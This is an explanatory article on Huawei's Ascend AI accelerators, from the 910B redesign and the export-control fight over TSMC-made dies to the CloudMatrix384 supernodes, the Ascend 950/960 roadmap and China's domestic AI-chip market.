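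According to TechInsights, Huawei could no longer supply systems with the Ascend 910, but customers could still rent the chip through Huawei Cloud. The sanctions also kept Huawei from improving the architecture or moving it to TSMC's 5-nanometre process. TechInsights concluded that Huawei could not realise its "AI dream" until it resolved the sanctions, but noted that the company was still profitable and held more than $20 billion in cash, enough to pay for a long redesign.

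### The Ascend 910B

CSET found the redesigned chip, the Ascend 910B, in technical documents from October 2022, and thinks Huawei probably did not market it before early 2023. Huawei never formally unveiled it, as heise online's *Chinese chips* noted in 2024, so outsiders had to work out its specifications from documents for servers and other products. CSET believes SMIC, a mainland Chinese foundry, makes the chip on its 7-nanometre process. The table combines CSET's data with die sizes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, which describes photographs of the silicon published by a chip enthusiast. The clock speeds were calculated from the peak performance and the number of cores.

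| | Ascend 910 (2019) | Ascend 910B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 456 mm² | 666 mm² |
| Active cores | 30–32 | 20–25 |
| Vector units per core | 1 | 2 |
| Clock speed, fastest model | about 1.2 GHz | about 1.8 GHz |
| Shared L2 buffer | 32 MB | 192 MB |
| HBM capacity | 32 GB | up to 64 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | up to 1.6 TB/s |
| Peak in FP16, fastest model | 320 TFLOPS | 400 TFLOPS |

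The second vector unit eases the bottleneck that had worried the designers of the original core. In the 256×256 example, 16 vector operations per result now fit into the cube's computing time, up from eight.

In the 910B, Huawei also split the cube and vector units into separate cores, each with its own scalar unit, buffers and transfer engines, according to Wróblewski and colleagues at Huawei's research centre in Zurich. Cube and vector cores can exchange data only through the L2 buffer or HBM. The researchers write that this greatly simplifies the logic, but that each transfer may add a lot of overhead. In the earlier example, the original core passed 256 KB of results straight to its vector unit. In the 910B, the cube core must write those results to the L2 buffer or HBM, and a vector core must then read them back.

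The larger L2 buffer shortens this detour, since more intermediate results can stay on the chip. The 51 MB output of the ResNet-50 layer discussed earlier was too large for the original buffer but fills just over a quarter of the new one. Huawei shrank the L0 and L1 buffers inside each core to make room.

Memory bandwidth grew roughly in proportion to arithmetic speed. The fastest 910B must perform 250 operations per byte from HBM to reach its peak, compared with about 260 for the fastest original model. The 910B4, a cheaper version with 20 cores and a peak of 280 TFLOPS, appears to have two stacks of memory instead of four, which halves its bandwidth to 0.8 TB/s and raises the requirement to 350 operations per byte.

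### How much of the increase was real

The 910B's stated peak performance was 80 TFLOPS, or 25%, higher than the original chip's. CSET attributes half of the increase to the higher clock speed, a quarter to the second vector unit, and a quarter to a change in how Huawei counts operations. Huawei counted only the cubes' operations for the original chip but added those of the vector units for the 910B.

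CSET's calculations for the 910B use 8,704 operations per core per cycle. This equals 8,192 for the cube plus 256 for each of the two vector units, the same rates that Huawei published for the original core. The two peaks are therefore:

Ascend 910: 32 cores × 8,192 operations × 1.22 billion cycles per second ≈ 320 TFLOPS

Ascend 910B: 25 cores × 8,704 operations × 1.84 billion cycles per second ≈ 400 TFLOPS

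Including the original chip's vector units adds about 10 TFLOPS (32 × 256 × 1.22 billion operations per second), for a total of 330. CSET's total of 340 reflects twice that increase, probably because CSET applied the figure of 8,704 to both chips, which assumes two vector units per core when the original chip has only one.

The second vector unit would add another 10 TFLOPS to the original chip. The remaining 60 TFLOPS are the gain from the higher clock speed minus the loss from using fewer cores.

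| Cause of the increase | CSET's estimate | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Change in counting | 20 TFLOPS | 10 TFLOPS |
| Second vector unit | 20 TFLOPS | 10 TFLOPS |
| Higher clock speed, minus lost cores | 40 TFLOPS | 60 TFLOPS |

Both columns are estimates. The clock speeds are calculated from rounded peak performance figures, and the shares depend on the order in which the changes are applied. For instance, the second vector unit adds 12 TFLOPS at the 910B's clock speed and core count. The last row combines two large, opposite effects: the 50% rise in clock speed would have added about 160 TFLOPS to the cubes of a 32-core chip, but the loss of seven cores removed about 100.

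The correction makes little difference to CSET's broader conclusion. Counting vector units on both sides gives an increase of 21% by the recalculation and 18% by CSET's figures. Neither figure includes the gains from the larger buffer and faster memory, which speed up real programs without changing the peak.

### Fewer cores on a larger die

CSET offers two explanations for the smaller number of cores. The first is poor yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. The 910B might still have 32 cores, with Huawei switching off the defective ones. The second is scarce capacity. Huawei might have designed a smaller die with fewer cores to fit more dies on each of SMIC's wafers. CSET calculates that removing six cores from the original die would raise the number of dies per wafer from 120 to 131.

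The photographs contradict both explanations in their simple form. They show a die with 25 cores, so Huawei did not start from 32, and the die is 46% larger than the original. Tom's Hardware thinks the die is larger most likely because SMIC's process packs circuits less densely than TSMC's N7+, and that improvements to the cores are unlikely to explain the growth. But its article does not consider the L2 buffer, which grew by 160 MB and must occupy part of the extra area.

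Yield can still explain why the number of active cores varies between 20 and 25. Manufacturers can use dies with small defects by switching off the faulty cores. CSET also believes that Huawei lowered the top model from 25 cores to 24. If the die has only 25 cores, the original specification required all of them to work, and the change suggests that flawless dies were rare.

Manufacturing capacity remains a plausible reason for designing only 25 cores, though the saving was probably modest. About 80 dies of 666 mm² fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Seven more cores of the original size would have added 40 mm² to each die and reduced the number per wafer to about 75. Seven cores with two vector units, made on a less dense process, would have reduced it further.

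The yield appears to have been low. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a source who said that about 20% of the dies were fully functional, or 16 per wafer. This figure leaves out dies that work with reduced performance. CSIS was told that customers had little interest in those, but Huawei does offer models with 20 cores, so the usable share may have been higher. Huawei also had to divide SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity between the 910B and its phone processors.

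### Dies from TSMC

In October 2024, evidence emerged that TSMC, as well as SMIC, had made the 910B. TechInsights had bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down its processor to examine it, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Bloomberg (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the processor was a 910B made by TSMC. That month, TSMC halted shipments to a Chinese customer while investigating how one of its chips had ended up in a Huawei product.

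Reuters reported that the orders had come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) noted that Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. Huawei and TSMC both denied having worked together in recent years. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* raised the possibility that TSMC had made the dies before the sanctions took effect.

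Later events make it unlikely that the dies came from an old stockpile. The United States put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025. In April, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, and that the chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the 910B (The Japan Times, 2025). TechInsights later examined the 910C, a package of two compute dies, and found TSMC silicon there too. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC responded that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer or more advanced one. The evidence that TSMC made the dies is therefore strong, but the account of how they reached Huawei depends more on unnamed sources and on the US government's actions against Sophgo.

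In the Reuters report, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimated that nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's order probably went to Huawei. CSIS alleged that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies, according to Fortune (2025). At 16 fully functional dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed 125,000 wafers to produce two million dies.

Reuters also reported that TSMC might face a penalty of more than $1 billion. BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* explains that fines can reach twice the value of the transactions, so a penalty of that size implies sales of at least $500 million. Notebookcheck wrote that TSMC had been fined $1 billion, but Reuters reported only a possible penalty.

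The supply through Sophgo exposed a weakness in the 2020 rule, which required a licence only if the foundry knew that Huawei was the destination. In early 2025, the outgoing Biden administration introduced a rule that required foundries to find out who their end customers were. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. In August 2026, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, demanded enforcement in a letter in which he called Sophgo a front company for Huawei. Three months later, a new US rule barred foundries from relying on a customer's own statement of how powerful a chip is (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

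CSET's description of the 910B as "a true Chinese-made alternative" to Nvidia's A100 needs qualification. Huawei designed the chip in China, and SMIC apparently made some of the dies, but TSMC made a large number of them. A participant in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* acknowledged that SMIC's share is unknown. Tom's Hardware reports only that SMIC is believed to have made the photographed die, so that die may also have come from TSMC. If it did, its size is little evidence about SMIC's process.

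### Effects of the controls

CSET concludes that the controls "almost certainly slowed" Huawei. The company needed at least two years to redesign the chip for another foundry, and the new version's peak performance was only about a fifth higher. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia tripled its peak performance, from 312 TFLOPS for the A100 to 989.5 for the H100. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei had been among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, so an Ascend chip on that process would have been a natural next step. Instead, Huawei had to use a 7-nanometre process without the EUV machines that TSMC had used for the original chip. The comparison with Nvidia cannot show how good an unrestricted successor would have been, but a better process would very probably have allowed more cores.

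Others argue that the controls spurred China to make its own chips. US Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave this view some support in May 2020, when he said that Huawei had stepped up an "indigenization effort" since the listing. The chip's design is weak evidence for it, because Huawei announced the Ascend series seven months before the listing. The change of foundry is stronger evidence, because Huawei had little commercial reason to move its most advanced chips to a foundry with an inferior process and low yields while TSMC was available. The 2020 rule gave it a reason to switch, and SMIC gained a major customer for its 7-nanometre process.

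The two claims are compatible, since a country can build up its own production and still get worse chips, or fewer of them, than it could have bought abroad. The TSMC dies weaken the evidence for both. Huawei got millions of dies from TSMC that effective controls would have denied it, so the number of Ascend chips in use understates how much full enforcement could have slowed the company and overstates what SMIC achieved. The ChinaTalk participant also concluded that if TSMC made more of the 910Bs than people assume, enforcement was worse than it seemed, but SMIC was also having more trouble making chips.

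## The Ascend line as the base of China's AI training hardware (2020–2026)

TSMC planned to stop shipping to Huawei after September 2020, but customers in China kept using the Ascend 910s they already had. Government-backed computing centres in cities such as Changsha and Chongqing installed Ascend hardware, and Peng Cheng Laboratory had a cluster of 4,096 chips. In *PanGu-α* (2021), Zeng, Ren and colleagues describe using 2,048 Ascend 910s to train a Chinese language model slightly larger than OpenAI's GPT-3.

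### Training PanGu-α

The team trained three models, with 2.6, 13 and 207 billion weights, on text filtered from about 80 TB of raw data. Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University supported the work. The largest model takes about 750 GB to store, but one Ascend 910 has only 32 GB of memory. Training needs several times as much memory as storing the model, because the chips must also keep a gradient for each weight (the direction in which it should change) and the data that the optimiser uses to adjust it.

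Links between chips are fastest inside a server, slower between servers in a rack and slowest between racks. The team divided the work accordingly:

- The eight chips in a server shared every layer. Each held an eighth of the large weight matrices, so they had to exchange partial results within each layer.
- The 16 servers in a rack each held four of the model's 64 layers and passed their results on to the next server.
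- The 16 racks each held a complete copy of the model and trained it on different text. They only had to combine their gradients, which they could do while the backward pass was still running.

8 chips × 16 servers × 16 racks = 2,048 chips

Each chip therefore held 1/128 of the model, or about 1.6 billion weights. Mixed-precision training usually takes 16 bytes per weight: four for the FP16 weight and its gradient, and 12 for the optimiser's FP32 data. That totals 26 GB, leaving little room for the layers' results. The team also divided the optimiser's data among the 16 copies of the model, which reduces the estimated total to about 8 GB. To save more memory, the chips discarded intermediate results in the forward pass and recalculated them in the backward pass. Programmers only had to mark how to split each matrix, and MindSpore inserted the necessary transfers.

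After 130,000 of 260,000 training steps, the team moved half of the chips to other experiments. The error was still falling when training ended, so the researchers considered their models under-trained. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 19.33 for the smallest model, 17.69 for the middle one and 15.59 for the largest. The largest model was therefore about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

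Training data, as well as size, contributed to this improvement. The test text came from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that made up 63% of the largest model's training mix but only 10% of the smaller models'. The benchmark tables cover only the two smaller models. The 2.6-billion-weight version beat CPM, a Chinese model of the same size, on most of 16 tasks. The team showed samples of the largest model's writing and judged about 90% acceptable in its best categories, such as poetry and summaries. The project showed that a large Ascend cluster could complete such a run, but it is weaker evidence of efficiency because the description of the training system omits training speed.

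### From the 910 to the 910C

The 910C keeps the 16×16×16 cube and the 910B's separate cube and vector cores. In language models, this separation adds data transfers during attention, the step that relates each token to the others. A cube core multiplies two matrices to get a table of scores, a vector core converts the scores into proportions, and a cube core multiplies the result by a third matrix. Each block of scores therefore passes through shared memory twice, once on its way to the vector core and once, as proportions, on its way back to a cube core.

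Other changes fixed weaknesses of the 2019 chip, including its lack of FP32 matrix multiplication. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang et al., 2026) lists 74 TFLOPS for FP32 matrix multiplication on a 20-core 910B, a quarter of its FP16 rate. The 910C also supports BF16, a 16-bit format with the same range as FP32, so programs no longer need to scale up the error before the backward pass.

The 910C has two compute dies that share eight stacks of memory. CSET's account of the 910C predates this two-die product. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores per die, while Xue and colleagues list 25 and 50. Both counts are consistent with the photographed 910B die, which has 25 cube cores, if Huawei disables one. *Ascend to Science* gives a peak of 378.9 TFLOPS per die, which equals 25 cores × 8,192 operations per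 cycle × 1.85 GHz, so the figure probably describes a die with every core active.

Huawei's efficiency figures imply a peak of about 1,500 TOPS in INT8 for the whole package. The cube usually runs INT8 at twice its FP16 rate, so the FP16 peak would be about 750 TFLOPS, three quarters of the H100's. Huawei needs two large dies to reach that peak, while Nvidia uses one for the H100.

### CloudMatrix384

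Because Huawei could not get a better manufacturing process, it connected more chips. Eric Xu has acknowledged that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's but expressed confidence in the company's clusters, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*. A supernode is a group of chips with links so fast that software can treat them almost as one large server. CloudMatrix384 connects 384 910C packages and 192 Kunpeng CPUs. Its combined FP16 peak is about 290,000 TFLOPS, roughly equal to that of 290 H100s.

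Adding chips helps only if they can exchange data quickly. The PanGu-α team had kept its most frequent exchanges inside servers of eight chips. In CloudMatrix384, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the added delay is under a microsecond, according to Zuo and colleagues. Engineers can therefore split a model layer across many more chips.

This suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion weights but uses 39 billion per token, with eight of 256 experts active in each layer. PanGu-α used all of its 207 billion weights for every token, so the newer model needs about a fifth of the arithmetic per token. But the chips must constantly send tokens to whichever chips hold the right experts. Zuo and colleagues write that the design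 of CloudMatrix384 predates the wide adoption of such models, so the fit was partly luck.

The network needs a lot of hardware, with 448 switch chips for 384 AI processors. Each of the 48 servers contains seven switch chips, and the other 112 connect the servers to each other. The two tiers of switches have 5,376 links between them. Four of the system's 16 racks hold only communication equipment.

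For a planned supernode with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, Huawei has developed optical units that sit close to the switch chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that 5,500 of them replace 40,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) puts the number of replaced modules at 48,000. The saving is at least 134 watts per AI chip, so without the new units the optical links would use at least that much, which is over a third of what an entire Ascend 910 card drew.

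China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes supernodes from the Chinese manufacturers Sugon and Lenovo as well as Huawei. It also describes competition shifting from single cards to whole systems.

### Serving large models

Serving a language model has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, in large matrix products that keep the cubes busy. In decoding, they generate one token at a time and reread the weights for each one, so memory bandwidth often limits speed.

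Engineers from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow tested both phases on CloudMatrix384 with DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. Each 910C package processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second and generated 1,943 tokens per second, with less than 50 milliseconds between a user's successive tokens. When the engineers lowered that limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second. The 910C has no circuits for FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses, so the engineers converted the model to INT8. They found the converted model about as accurate as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

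DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 generated tokens per second for each Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. By that measure, the 910C was 5% faster. Huawei emphasises speed divided by peak performance, which favours the chip with the lower peak. Using an FP8 peak of about 1,980 TFLOPS for the H800, this raises the 910C's lead from 5% to 38%. The conditions also differed, since DeepSeek measured its everyday service and Huawei ran a test with fixed-length inputs. Still, a 910C package with carefully written software can serve this model about as fast as an H800.

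An independent user had a much harder time. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes running two versions of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a single server with 16 Ascend 910 devices. One version graded other language models' answers, and the other answered questions about images. The server used vLLM-Ascend, an adaptation of a popular open-source program for serving models.

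The software needed 12 patches before both versions worked. Some errors caused crashes, but others silently corrupted the output. One error appeared only when the model was split into consecutive stages, and the standard text-only setup never split it that way. Yu also had to switch off several features meant to speed up the system. The grading service worked best with about four request streams. With six, requests piled up and total output fell. The chips also stopped at irregular intervals under heavy load, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

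Yu traces most of these problems to software, especially an immature compiler and library of operations, and to untested combinations of features. Software could also have caused the chip stoppages, although they look like hardware faults because the device itself reports them. According to the error messages, the memory transfer engine received an address outside the valid range. Software specifies every transfer on a Da Vinci core, so a mistake in one of the library's programs could produce this error. Yu suspects such mistakes but could not isolate one.

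Both versions eventually ran correctly, and Yu calls the hardware capable. The study is limited to one server, one generation of the software and two unusually demanding models, and it includes no controlled comparison with Nvidia's chips. Even so, it helps explain why many customers may be unable to match Huawei's own results. Huawei's engineers could optimise a single model for one system, while most users depend on general software.

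Better software can fix the crashes and the missing combinations of features, but only hardware changes can give the 910C FP8 circuits, more memory bandwidth and a direct data path between its cube and vector cores.

Chinese developers have begun to help with Ascend's software. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published a set of software components for the chips. According to Huxiu, TileKernels lets programmers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend hardware, and DeepGEMM-Ascend does the same for DeepSeek's existing matrix library. Developers can keep more of their code as a result, though they still have to tune and test each model.

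### The Ascend 950 and 960

The successors to the 910C come in versions for different tasks. The table gives Huawei's planned figures as summarised in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. One PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS, and the last column divides peak performance by memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Peak in FP8 | Memory | Bandwidth | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, for prefill and recommendation | 1 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 625 |
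| 950DT, for decoding and training | 1 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 250 |
| 960 | 2 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 208 |
| 970 | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 278 |

The two versions of the 950 have the same peak compute but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill, which reuses each weight for many tokens, so it can use slower and presumably cheaper memory. The 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth, for work that reuses data less.

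The 950's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is a third lower than the 910C's 1,500 TOPS. Its advantages are support for FP8, which suits training better than INT8, and for a 4-bit format that doubles the peak. The 960 would be the first to exceed the 910C's 8-bit peak. Researchers such as Xue and colleagues still called the core of the 910 series Da Vinci in 2026, but it is unclear whether Huawei uses the name for the 950.

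In September 2026, Huawei announced that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use. Eric Xu told reporters, however, that the 950PR was on the market only in small numbers and that supernodes with the 950DT were still in testing. He expected volume deliveries of the 950DT supernodes to begin around the end of the year. Customers therefore still depended largely on the 910 series for training.

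Huawei now plans to have the 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that the training version has moved up by three quarters, but that production capacity remains short and no datasheet has yet confirmed some of the announced figures. Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

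### Supply and market share

Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its Atlas 900 supernodes by September 2025, according to CGTN (2025). A year later, the company said that more than 1,000 supernodes with the 910C were in use. If each contains 384 packages, they hold about 384,000 packages, or 768,000 dies. CSIS says Huawei obtained two million or more dies from TSMC, which could have supplied all of these supernodes. The deployments are therefore good evidence of demand, but weak evidence of how many chips SMIC can make.

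Demand for Ascend chips exceeds supply. In August, Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported that the 910C had sold out and that domestic chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200. Xu said that Ascend production was far from meeting domestic demand and urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. Another Huawei executive acknowledged that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up with demand and that the country was still developing EUV machines.

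According to a Reuters report cited by Huxiu, the quoted price of a 950DT card rose by 20 to 50% in two months, to at least 250,000 yuan, and the price of a 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to over 80,000. Reuters attributed part of the increase to the cost of high-bandwidth memory, so more capacity at SMIC alone would not end the shortage.

Xu also said that, based on the data available to Huawei, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market. He gave no percentage and did not explain the calculation. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, cites an unattributed projection that Ascend's share will reach roughly 60% by the end of 2026, which deserves little weight without a source.

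It is nonetheless plausible that Huawei has passed Nvidia in current sales, because Nvidia now sells very little in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share of the Chinese market before the export controls at about 95%, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The United States later allowed limited sales of the H200, but by then Beijing was encouraging companies to buy domestic chips. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $89 billion. Huawei's lead thus reflects decisions by both governments as well as the quality of its chips. A lead in sales also does not mean that Ascend provides most of China's AI computing, since Chinese companies still use Nvidia chips they bought earlier.

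Besides Huawei, the Chinese chip designer Iluvatar CoreX has also benefited. Reuters reported that the company had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips.

### Sales abroad

Before the shortage became acute, Huawei explored Malaysia and Egypt as markets, and in June 2026 its cloud division was considering Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put its global plans on hold. Xu himself said only that Huawei had no plans for now to expand overseas on a full scale.

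On 30 November, Huawei Cloud nevertheless opened its Ascend 950 computing service to customers outside China, two months after the domestic launch. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) notes that the division's chief executive had announced this timetable in September, so the opening did not reverse that month's decision. Huawei rents out computing time and keeps the chips, so it can start with a small number, share them among many customers and limit how much it offers abroad, whereas any chip sold to a foreign buyer would no longer be available to the Chinese market.
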